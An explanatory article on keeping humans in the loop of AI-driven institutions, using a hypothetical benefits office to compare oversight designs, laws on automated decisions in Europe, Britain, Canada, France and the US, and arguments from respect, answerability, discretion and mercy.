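# Humans in the loop in AI-driven institutions: which decisions should stay with people

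## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person whose contribution an automated process needs before any decision takes effect. The phrase comes from control engineering, where a loop is the cycle of measuring, deciding and acting that keeps a machine on course. It now appears wherever organisations hand decisions to artificial intelligence, including in lending, medicine, welfare and war, usually as an assurance that a person still makes the final decision. People use the phrase for very different arrangements, and how far the assurance can be trusted depends on what that person can actually do.

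The differences matter most in an AI-driven institution, meaning an organisation with authority or wide influence over people, in which AI systems make or largely shape a substantial share of the decisions. Courts, agencies, insurers and armies can all become AI-driven. Human agency is at stake, meaning people's actual ability to shape, challenge and change the decisions and rules that govern them. It can be damaged by a single bad decision that nobody catches, or by gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in many small steps, without any seizure of power.

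The debate over autonomous weapons gave the vocabulary an early, precise form. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) sorted robotic weapons into three classes. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. An out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the US Defense Department's closest term for an on-the-loop weapon was "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". Governments still disagree about how to regulate these weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and others in November 2026 blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting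 an instrument whose legal force is undecided. The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

In civilian use, the term has taken on a broader meaning. *AI under supervision* (2024), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, counts both the doctor who uses AI for a first look at an X-ray and the worker who cleans the system's training data as humans in the loop. That definition suits a study of all the ways people affect a system's quality, but it is too broad for identifying who can stop a decision, because the worker who cleans the data never sees one.

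### A benefits office with 100,000 claims

A hypothetical public office decides 100,000 claims a year for help with rent and living costs, about 400 every working day. An AI system reads each application, checks it against tax, payroll and housing records, and recommends paying a certain amount, refusing, or asking for more evidence. Caseworkers know the benefit rules and can open any file. An audit team studies results in bulk. The director answers to a minister, and the minister to parliament. A family can lose its home because of a wrong refusal, and a wrong payment can become a debt a year later.

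Real agencies are close to this. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out Universal Credit claims for review, and it says staff will make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). In the United States, Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in tools that analyse food-assistance cases and flag possible problems, Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The interest is partly financial, because most states with payment error rates of at least 6 per cent will eventually have to pay up to 15 per cent of the cost of benefits, and the national error rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. But employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs blame a tool meant to speed up claims for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, Hogan (2026) reported in *As the VA leans on automation,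 errors in veterans' claims soar*.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish being "in" the loop from being "on" it by cause and effect instead of by spatial metaphor. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can step in to prevent, modify or override them. They compare the necessary contribution to a gate and the corrective one to a switch.

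In the benefits office, a gate means that no letter leaves until a caseworker signs it, even if signing becomes routine. A switch means that letters leave at six every evening unless a caseworker pulls one out. A caseworker who reads a letter and lets it go has not changed what happens to it, but Baum and Laux do not regard her as idle, because she would have stopped the letter if it had been wrong.

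Correction comes in three forms, which differ in when the person acts.

In the mode Baum and Laux call synchronous, a supervisor oversees the decision while it is being made, watching the outgoing queue, and can stop a refusal before it takes effect. The supervisor doesn't have to act immediately. If the office holds its letters until Friday and then sends whatever nobody has pulled, a supervisor who checks them on Thursday can still stop a refusal in time.

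People can review decisions afterwards. The audit team samples last month's refusals, finds that the system misreads the irregular income of self-employed people, and adjusts the system. This asynchronous correction helps next month's claimants, but it changes only the process, so people already refused gain nothing unless the office reopens their cases.

People can control a system *by limits set in advance*, fixing what it may do before it acts and revising those limits later. The director might rule that the system may never refuse someone over a missing document until the office has sent two reminders, or may never cut an existing payment by more than a tenth.

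Every design choice constrains what a system later does, so Baum and Laux give three conditions for treating a limit set in advance, which they call anticipatory, as human control rather than ordinary engineering. The person must be acting on a live process, must have a particular setting in mind, and must be able to inspect the results and revise the limit. A threshold that a director reviews every quarter is therefore human control, while one that the vendor fixed years ago and nobody can now alter is design. In their example, the driver of a self-driving car cannot correct an emergency stop while it is happening, but has some control over it if they can adjust the distance that triggers braking. Baum and Laux suggest that advance limits may stay workable where AI agents act too fast or in too great a volume for anyone to react, but they leave the full argument for later work.

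These labels apply to individual decisions rather than whole institutions. The benefits office could require a signature for every refusal, give supervisors an evening to veto payments, and let the system handle changes of address within fixed limits. Whether the office keeps a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant. The British trial shows that a caseworker may be necessary to the outcome of a review but have no part in choosing which claims are reviewed.

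### Approval and veto

An older approach places these arrangements on a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) listed ten levels, from full human control to full automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the list in 2000. In the wording that Baum and Laux quote, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, the computer goes ahead by itself unless someone vetoes the suggestion within a limited period.

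The step from approval at level 5 to veto at level 6 reverses what happens when nobody acts. If influenza keeps every caseworker at home for a day, 400 claims wait at level 5 until someone returns, while at level 6, 400 letters go out that no person has looked at. Smaller lapses have the same effect. If a caseworker still has fifty files open at half past five, those decisions are delayed under the approval rule but take effect unexamined under the veto rule. Baum and Laux therefore treat the step as a change of kind, from gate to switch, although it looks no larger than the other eight steps on the scale.

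Requiring a person's approval is not always better than giving them a veto, because a backlog of cases awaiting approval also hurts a family waiting for rent money. An office might reasonably require approval for refusals and allow only a veto for payments.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the scale also led designers to believe that more automation must mean less human control. He measures the two separately. A surgical robot can be highly automated and still give the surgeon finer control of the incision, while an airbag is highly automated and leaves no time for human control. Shneiderman notes that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people had taken the levels. In the benefits office, automating the record checks need not reduce the caseworkers' control, and could give them more time for the hard files.

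### Involvement on paper

Requiring a person to act at a gate does not ensure that they think about the decision. Meaningful human involvement requires someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. An organisation can include a reviewer in its chart without giving them any of these.

The clearest early example is a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to the writer Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, its operator has a veto but only about half a second to use it, and few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to matter, whatever the weapon's formal description. The operators' reluctance is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's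 output and discount evidence against it.

Caseworkers in a welfare office may have too little time to review an AI system's recommendations. If twenty caseworkers share 400 claims a day, each can spend about 22 minutes on a claim in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. With four caseworkers, that falls to four and a half minutes. Both offices may require a person to sign every letter, but caseworkers in the second don't have the time needed to override the system, which means making a decision that differs from its recommendation.

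People in the loop can also lack information. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a system from people who judge through it. Their test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by independent means. A caseworker who opens the payslips passes, but one who sees only the system's summary and a red or green mark has little basis for disagreeing. Long use of a system can blur this distinction even for experts. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has absorbed the warning system's criteria into her own sense of which patients are in danger, so the system influences her judgement even when she overrules an alert.

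In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to change it. Their strongest warning is that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no authority to prevent. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal suggests what can result. According to HIIG, tax authorities used an AI system, overseen by people, to look for possible fraud, and wrongly asked more than 20,000 parents to repay significant sums.

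A further difficulty is that a caseworker who signs claims all day is part of the process, so asking her to watch it for faults as well gives her two conflicting jobs. Baum and Laux would add an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation, and the framework of Gaube and colleagues shows where such people might sit. Some overseers correct single outputs as they appear. Others look for patterns across many cases and can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. Much of this overlaps with institution-level control, meaning human control over whether and how a system is used, rather than review of its single decisions. In the benefits office, it includes the power to switch the system off and go back to paper.

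Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better than someone who approves decisions perfunctorily. Their argument rests on definitions, and legislators have set their own. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

### Who must understand what

The reviewer and the claimant both need to understand what the system did. HIIG observes that opacity makes it harder for the reviewer to intervene and for the claimant to challenge the result, because the claimant cannot show that the decision was unlawful.

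Understandability is the degree to which a given group of people can grasp a decision, rule or system well enough to act on it or challenge it. It depends on the group, so publishing a system's code might make it understandable to a few engineers without helping a claimant.

The explanation given for a decision may not match how the decision was actually reached. Suppose the office writes to a claimant that it refused her claim because her income is too high, when the system's recommendation was based mainly on a gap in her address history. She understands the letter and sends new payslips, but the refusal stands because they don't address the gap.

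Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. It requires a usable explanation, a deadline people can meet, and an official with the power to reverse the result. People can't contest a decision if the office explains it well but allows no appeal, or allows an appeal but doesn't give the reasons they need to make one.

Different people in and around the office therefore need to understand different things:

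| Who | What they need to grasp | What it lets them do |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | The facts and the rule that settled the claim, and what would change the result | Send the right evidence, or appeal |
| Caseworker | Which evidence the system used, and where it tends to go wrong | Override a bad recommendation |
| Audit team | How results fall across thousands of claims and different groups | Adjust the system or tighten its limits |
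| Director, minister and parliament | What the system is for, whom it burdens, and what limits bind it | Decide whether and how the office uses it |

A claimant does not need the audit team's statistics to contest her refusal, but Parliament cannot govern the system by reading refusal letters one at a time.

### The question in two parts

Which decisions need people? And what conditions must be met instead when decisions are too fast, too numerous, or too hard to follow for people to take part?

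One answer is to keep people where their judgement, consent or power to refuse matters, especially in democratic processes, and to require that they can understand what the system does everywhere else. Another is to give each decision to whoever makes it better, human or machine. A third is to focus more on controlling institutions than on reviewing single cases. In the benefits office, these answers lead to different rules about who signs a refusal and what the office owes a claimant when no person signs it.

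## Where current law requires a person, and where it requires an explanation

Few laws give people a general right to a human decision-maker. Instead, legislators and courts attach narrower duties to particular decisions. Some rules forbid organisations from leaving a serious decision entirely to a machine, and some require that a trained person be able to override the machine. Others reserve the most serious decisions for officials, or allow automation only if the organisation can explain the result.

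### Europe's limit on fully automated decisions

The best-known limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met. There must be a decision about a person. The decision must be based solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. And it must have legal effects on that person or affect them in a similarly significant way, as the automatic refusal of an online credit application does.

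If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the person concerned never objects. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, decisions the person has explicitly consented to, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A welfare agency would normally need the last exception. Article 22 lists minimum safeguards only for contract and consent: the rights to obtain human intervention, to express one's view and to contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automation must provide them too. In these permitted cases, a human becomes involved only on request, after the decision has been made.

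The dispute behind the ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer's loan when the score was low. The CJEU concluded that calculating the score was itself a decision under Article 22 when the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank gave credit. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have owed her an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated.

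The score therefore fell under Article 22 even with a bank employee at the end of the process. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies when the scorer and the reviewer work for the same organisation. The judges relied partly on the gap in protection between separate companies, which does not exist when an agency runs its own system. Still, a caseworker who follows nearly every recommendation acts much like the banks in the SCHUFA case.

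Regulators enforce the article. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for making fully automated decisions about drivers (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*). Uber's software suspended accounts when it detected suspected fraud, and permanently closed some accounts with persistently low ratings. The authority also found Uber in breach for not telling drivers that it was making such decisions. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has chosen automated recruitment for its joint enforcement in 2027 (Privacy Track, *Automated Recruitment*).

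### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The change does not apply retroactively. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes it as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

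Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. When an organisation uses personal data to make a significant, solely automated decision about someone, Article 22C requires it to tell them about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. In most cases the organisation no longer needs consent, a contract or a specific legal power to automate such a decision.

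Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. An organisation may then automate a significant decision only with explicit consent, or if there are reasons of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This matters for welfare because many claims include medical evidence. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 already provides some of that legal authority, because it allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it.

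The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* doesn't define how much human involvement is meaningful. Article 22D lets a minister decide this for particular kinds of cases through regulations that Parliament must approve. Erskine-Fox reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

Police and intelligence services have separate rules. Police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must reconsider the automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. A decision therefore falls outside the rule if someone could have vetoed it, even if nobody examined it.

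*Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local councils, separates two legal functions of human review. Review can determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it can be a safeguard that the organisation owes to the person affected. These functions can conflict. A claimant has all the rights under Article 22C if nobody opened their file, but none if a caseworker properly considered it, even if the AI system strongly influenced the result. Organisations therefore have a reason to describe cursory review as meaningful.

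In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). According to the government scientific adviser Tom Crick in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee considers that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output.

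The committee asked for stronger rules on automated decisions, and for organisations to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. These are among its 20 formal recommendations, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). None is law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

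### What an official must find out before signing

If an official is meaningfully involved in a decision, Article 22C does not apply, but general public law still does. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that a duty from a 1970s dispute over grammar schools binds officials who act on AI recommendations.

In the *Tameside* case, a newly elected council abandoned a plan to replace its selective schools, which left it little time to choose pupils for them. Teachers threatened not to cooperate with the selection. The education secretary judged the council unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had never established whether the council could run a satisfactory selection without the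 teachers, so he had not informed himself adequately.

Huq applies this to an official who receives an AI recommendation. If the recommendation materially influences the decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much inquiry is enough would depend on the statute and on how heavily the official relies on the system. On Huq's argument, a decision could be unlawful because the caseworker didn't know how often the system misreads irregular wages, even if they knew everything in the claimant's file.

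Courts leave it mainly to public bodies to decide what to investigate. In *Plantagenet Alliance*, a 2014 case that Huq cites, the judges held that they would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. It isn't enough that further checks would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is sufficient when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard is adequate, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about that system becomes central to a rational decision.

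Huq's version would be easier for judges to apply, since it needs no new test. But they would probably find it easier to fault an agency that never checked its system than one that checked it badly. The law firm Browne Jacobson also applies *Tameside* to councils' use of AI, and warns that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it can't explain where key inputs came from or how good they were.

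In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a precedent under a different duty, the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force had an officer check each match, but this did not cure the failure.

The way a system presents its advice can also create legal problems, because an official with discretion must remain free to consider every option the law allows. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a body that can choose among several outcomes would unlawfully restrict its discretion if it only accepted or rejected an algorithm's recommendation. A caseworker who could lawfully pay part of a claim, or pay while waiting for documents, needs to see those options on the screen.

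### Europe's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk, and Article 14 requires human oversight of those it classes as high-risk. These include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Some systems on the Act's high-risk list are exempt because they do only narrow or preparatory work, but a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

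Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says exactly how to do this or who the person is.

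A supervisor with a working veto can satisfy Article 14, which has no general requirement that a person approve each output. Its ordinary standard is therefore a human on the loop. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, no one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

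None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, credit and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027, the date also given by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. High-risk AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope.

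The official reasons for the delay are that the technical standards and the national bodies meant to check compliance were late. The same regulation weakened organisations' general duty to ensure that employees working with AI understood it sufficiently. Organisations must now take measures to support that understanding. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need competence and training under Article 26 once it applies.

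### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, covers federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions or to support officials in making them. Because it covers both uses, it avoids the incentive in British law to relabel fully automated decisions as recommendations. Departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns each system one of four levels based on how serious and how reversible its effects are.

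At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, where effects are hard to reverse or irreversible, people must take part at defined points and a person must make the final decision. As first issued, the directive also required more explanation at higher levels. For the most routine systems, a page of common questions and answers could be enough. At Level II, a person refused a benefit could ask for an explanation, and at Levels III and IV the department had to send one with every refusal.

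The score determines the level, and the department using the system answers the questions that produce it. Level III begins above 50 per cent. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available marks for reducing risks gets a 15 per cent deduction, which can bring a system that scores 55 down to Level II. Good testing and consultation may thus remove the requirement for a human decision. That is sensible if the precautions make errors rare, but they do not make it easier for a person hurt by a wrong decision to undo it. The directive is also a government policy rather than an Act of Parliament, and it does not bind provinces or private companies.

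Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows a fully automated administrative decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor room for evaluation. Charging a fixed fee could meet the second condition, but deciding whether someone's hardship is exceptional could not, even if the sum is small, because it requires judgement.

### Explanation as a condition of automation

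In France, an agency must not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm it can't explain. The Constitutional Council set out this rule in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, when it upheld a law that let agencies make such decisions by algorithm alone.

The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. The agency must say that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the main features of how it worked. If it cannot disclose the operating principles without breaching a protected secret, it may not rely solely on that algorithm. An affected person can ask the agency to reconsider, and the agency may not then rely on the algorithm alone. It may never decide solely by algorithm if the algorithm processes sensitive data.

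The Council also required the agency to control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An agency therefore may not rely solely on a system that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. This still allows some machine learning, since an agency can train a model, test it and then freeze it. But a frozen model with millions of parameters may still be impossible to explain in detail, and the ruling makes no exception for accurate models.

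The CJEU has set out what a good explanation contains. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the court held to mean the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not use either. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

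Because of the word "actually", a plausible reason that played no part in the result would not meet this standard. An example is the letter about income sent to a claimant whose real problem was her address history. Companies also may not simply invoke trade secrets. They must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even if the decision wasn't solely automated, so a claimant could use it when a caseworker signed the refusal. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the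 main elements of the decision. The article is separate from the postponed high-risk requirements, but it covers only systems classed as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Rules in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, and its strongest protections predate modern AI. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a state to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The state must tell them why it plans to stop the payments and let them respond, and an impartial decision-maker must explain the decision and cite the evidence for it. The case concerned people already receiving benefits, so it protects new applicants less.

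Under federal Regulation B, a lender that provides a statement of reasons for refusing credit must give the specific, principal reasons. It may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The rule applies whether a person or a model made the decision, and it does not require a human reviewer.

Federal agencies work under a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing.

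California has gone further in regulating private companies. Since January 2025, Senate Bill 1120 has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may make that judgement. Approvals don't require this review, so the law requires a person where a mistake would deprive a patient of treatment.

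The state's privacy agency has also defined human involvement more precisely than the British Act. Under its regulations on automated decision-making, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with other relevant information, and must have authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the regulations treat the decision as automated, and the company must give people notice, information about the logic and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. Businesses already using these systems for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, must comply by 1 January 2027.

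### One automatic refusal under different rules

Suppose the benefits office lets its system refuse a claim for rent money without a caseworker seeing the file. Whether this is lawful depends heavily on where the office is.

| Rule | Can the system refuse alone? | What the claimant can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Only if a law authorises it with safeguards, or another exception applies | A person's intervention, a chance to respond and contest, and the logic actually applied |
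| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, with extra conditions if the claim includes health or other sensitive data | Information, a chance to respond, a person's intervention, and a way to contest |
| French ruling 2018-765 DC | Only without sensitive data, and only if the office can explain the system in detail | Notice of the algorithm, an explanation, and reconsideration that doesn't rest on it alone |
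| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The Act does not forbid it, but a trained person must be able to override the system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Canada's directive, for a federal office | At Levels I and II only | An explanation and a way to challenge the decision |

Rules can overlap. A French office must satisfy the GDPR and the Constitutional Council's conditions, and from December 2027 it must also meet the AI Act's oversight duties.

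### Pledges on human control

The broader promises governments made in November 2026 give no one a legal right to a human decision. Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

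## The case for reserving some decisions to people

The common argument that people catch mistakes a machine would miss is a poor basis for a permanent rule reserving decisions to people, because machines keep improving. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) concede that this argument "will wear thin as technology evolves" and look instead for reasons that would still hold if a machine decided every case at least as well as a person.

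By 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had concluded that some functions should stay with people no matter what computers could do. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' remarks into questions, and he was alarmed when medical journals welcomed it as a possible treatment. Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, asks the narrower question of whether people have a right to have other humans make certain decisions about them. He doubts that such a right would cover traffic lights or queueing systems, but suggests it might cover decisions to kill, imprison, hire or dismiss someone, or to admit them to university.

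### Respect and answerability

The argument from respect begins with the human ability to step back from impulses, weigh reasons and choose. An institution that judges how someone has used this ability should treat them as a person who has it. Only a decision-maker with the same ability can fully do this, so people should make the decisions that judge someone's conduct.

Tasioulas uses criminal punishment to develop the argument. Punishing adults treats them as responsible for what they did, a form of respect not given to small children or animals. He suggests that this respect, in its fullest form, also requires a judge who can take responsibility. The argument applies to verdicts and sentences, and by extension to dismissals for misconduct. In the benefits office, it applies to a finding that a claimant lied, but hardly to calculating her rent allowance.

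This argument assumes that only a fellow reasoner can show this respect, which is doubtful. A claimant might feel better treated by a system that takes in her whole file than by an official who skims it. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even if the human might make more errors. Dhami would choose the algorithm. Her report suggests that people value something besides accuracy, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy an institution should give up for it. Tasioulas leaves that open, and accepts that the value may vanish if the decisions systematically depart from the law.

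The argument from answerability covers more decisions. Anyone who seriously damages another person's interests owes that person a justification, and must accept blame if the justification is bad. An AI system can produce a justification but can't commit itself to one or bear the blame. So a human must take responsibility for every decision that does serious damage, including refusals of benefits or treatment as well as prison sentences.

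Whoever answers for a decision needs reasons that justify it. Tasioulas gives the example of Lex Machina, a system that predicts the outcomes of US patent cases more accurately than patent lawyers, using data such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court adopted its predictions as rulings, many might be correct, but no judge could justify a ruling by citing which law firms were involved.

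Tasioulas thinks the responsibility of the people who designed or chose the system is too remote and too widely spread to replace that of a judge who decided the case. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that when AI takes over a role, responsibility moves to other people but never disappears. On their view, the director might answer for all 100,000 decisions. She could justify adopting the system, but she couldn't tell a particular family why it lost its rent money unless somebody examined the file. Answerability therefore requires a person who can examine the case, though not necessarily before the letter goes out.

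### Discretion and mercy

The argument from discretion concerns cases that nobody foresaw, where someone's circumstances are so unusual that applying the normal rule would defeat its purpose. Recognising these cases takes judgement that no one can reduce to further rules. Where such exceptions matter, a person with the power to depart from the rule should decide. The argument applies to sentencing, university admissions, hardship payments and the use of force, but not to charging a fixed fee.

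Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), argue that automating a decision can change it before anyone applies a rule, because the institution has to turn each case into data, and facts that are hard to measure drop out or lose weight. In sentencing, a tool can estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but the judge still has to decide how much that should count toward a just punishment. People may argue about whether the prediction is accurate and neglect this harder question. The question of guilt can have a correct answer, they argue, but no sentence is "accurate", because its length depends on disputed purposes of punishment. Even the prediction is hard to check, since the sentence affects what the defendant does later.

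Their example from law school admissions shows the same shift. A school might train a system to select applicants who will pass the bar exam and find well-paid jobs. The system could pass over someone who would need a second attempt at the exam, or who wanted to do poorly paid public interest work. The school would in effect have adopted a policy of producing high earners without anyone having chosen it.

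Solove and Matsumi also hold that machines cannot yet make value judgements, but that claim is now less convincing. Current language models can process a claimant's letter about her hardship as well as her payslips, so fewer facts need to be left out. People also reduce complicated things to numbers without AI, as in the magazine rankings of law schools that Solove and Matsumi criticise. But someone still has to decide how far hardship should outweigh cost. Officials can settle part of that in advance for all claimants, which weakens the case for having a person decide every case.

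Wood and Rebera go further and argue that nobody can write practical judgement down as rules. Following Aristotle, they describe it as a trained ability to see what matters in a situation. Rules in every practical field have exceptions, and in their view recognising one takes more than applying another rule. Suppose a targeting system correctly identifies an enemy soldier who is a lawful target, but the soldier is bathing or lying in the sun. A human may see a reason to hold fire that nobody thought to include in the system's rules.

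They add that if people could codify this ability, developers would probably have built it into machines. The inference is weak, because engineers use machine learning when they can't write the rules, as with recognising a cat in a photograph, and a system might learn this ability from examples too. Wood and Rebera make a better point about opaque systems, whose users can't see what led to an output. When such a system departs from a rule, a supervisor may be unable to tell whether it has found a real exception or malfunctioned.

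But they don't want people to decide everything. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up, and advise a commander to consider using an opaque system if she would otherwise have too little judgement left for the decisions that need it. By the same reasoning, the benefits office might automate changes of address so that its caseworkers are fresh for claims that could end in eviction.

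Mercy goes further than making exceptions, because it means treating people more leniently than they deserve. It matters in sentencing, in parole, and when a claimant asks a benefits office to write off a debt she really does owe. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, call mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the theme of a February 2026 lecture by Brennan-Marquez was that legal rules cannot fully explain mercy, because it is by definition undeserved.

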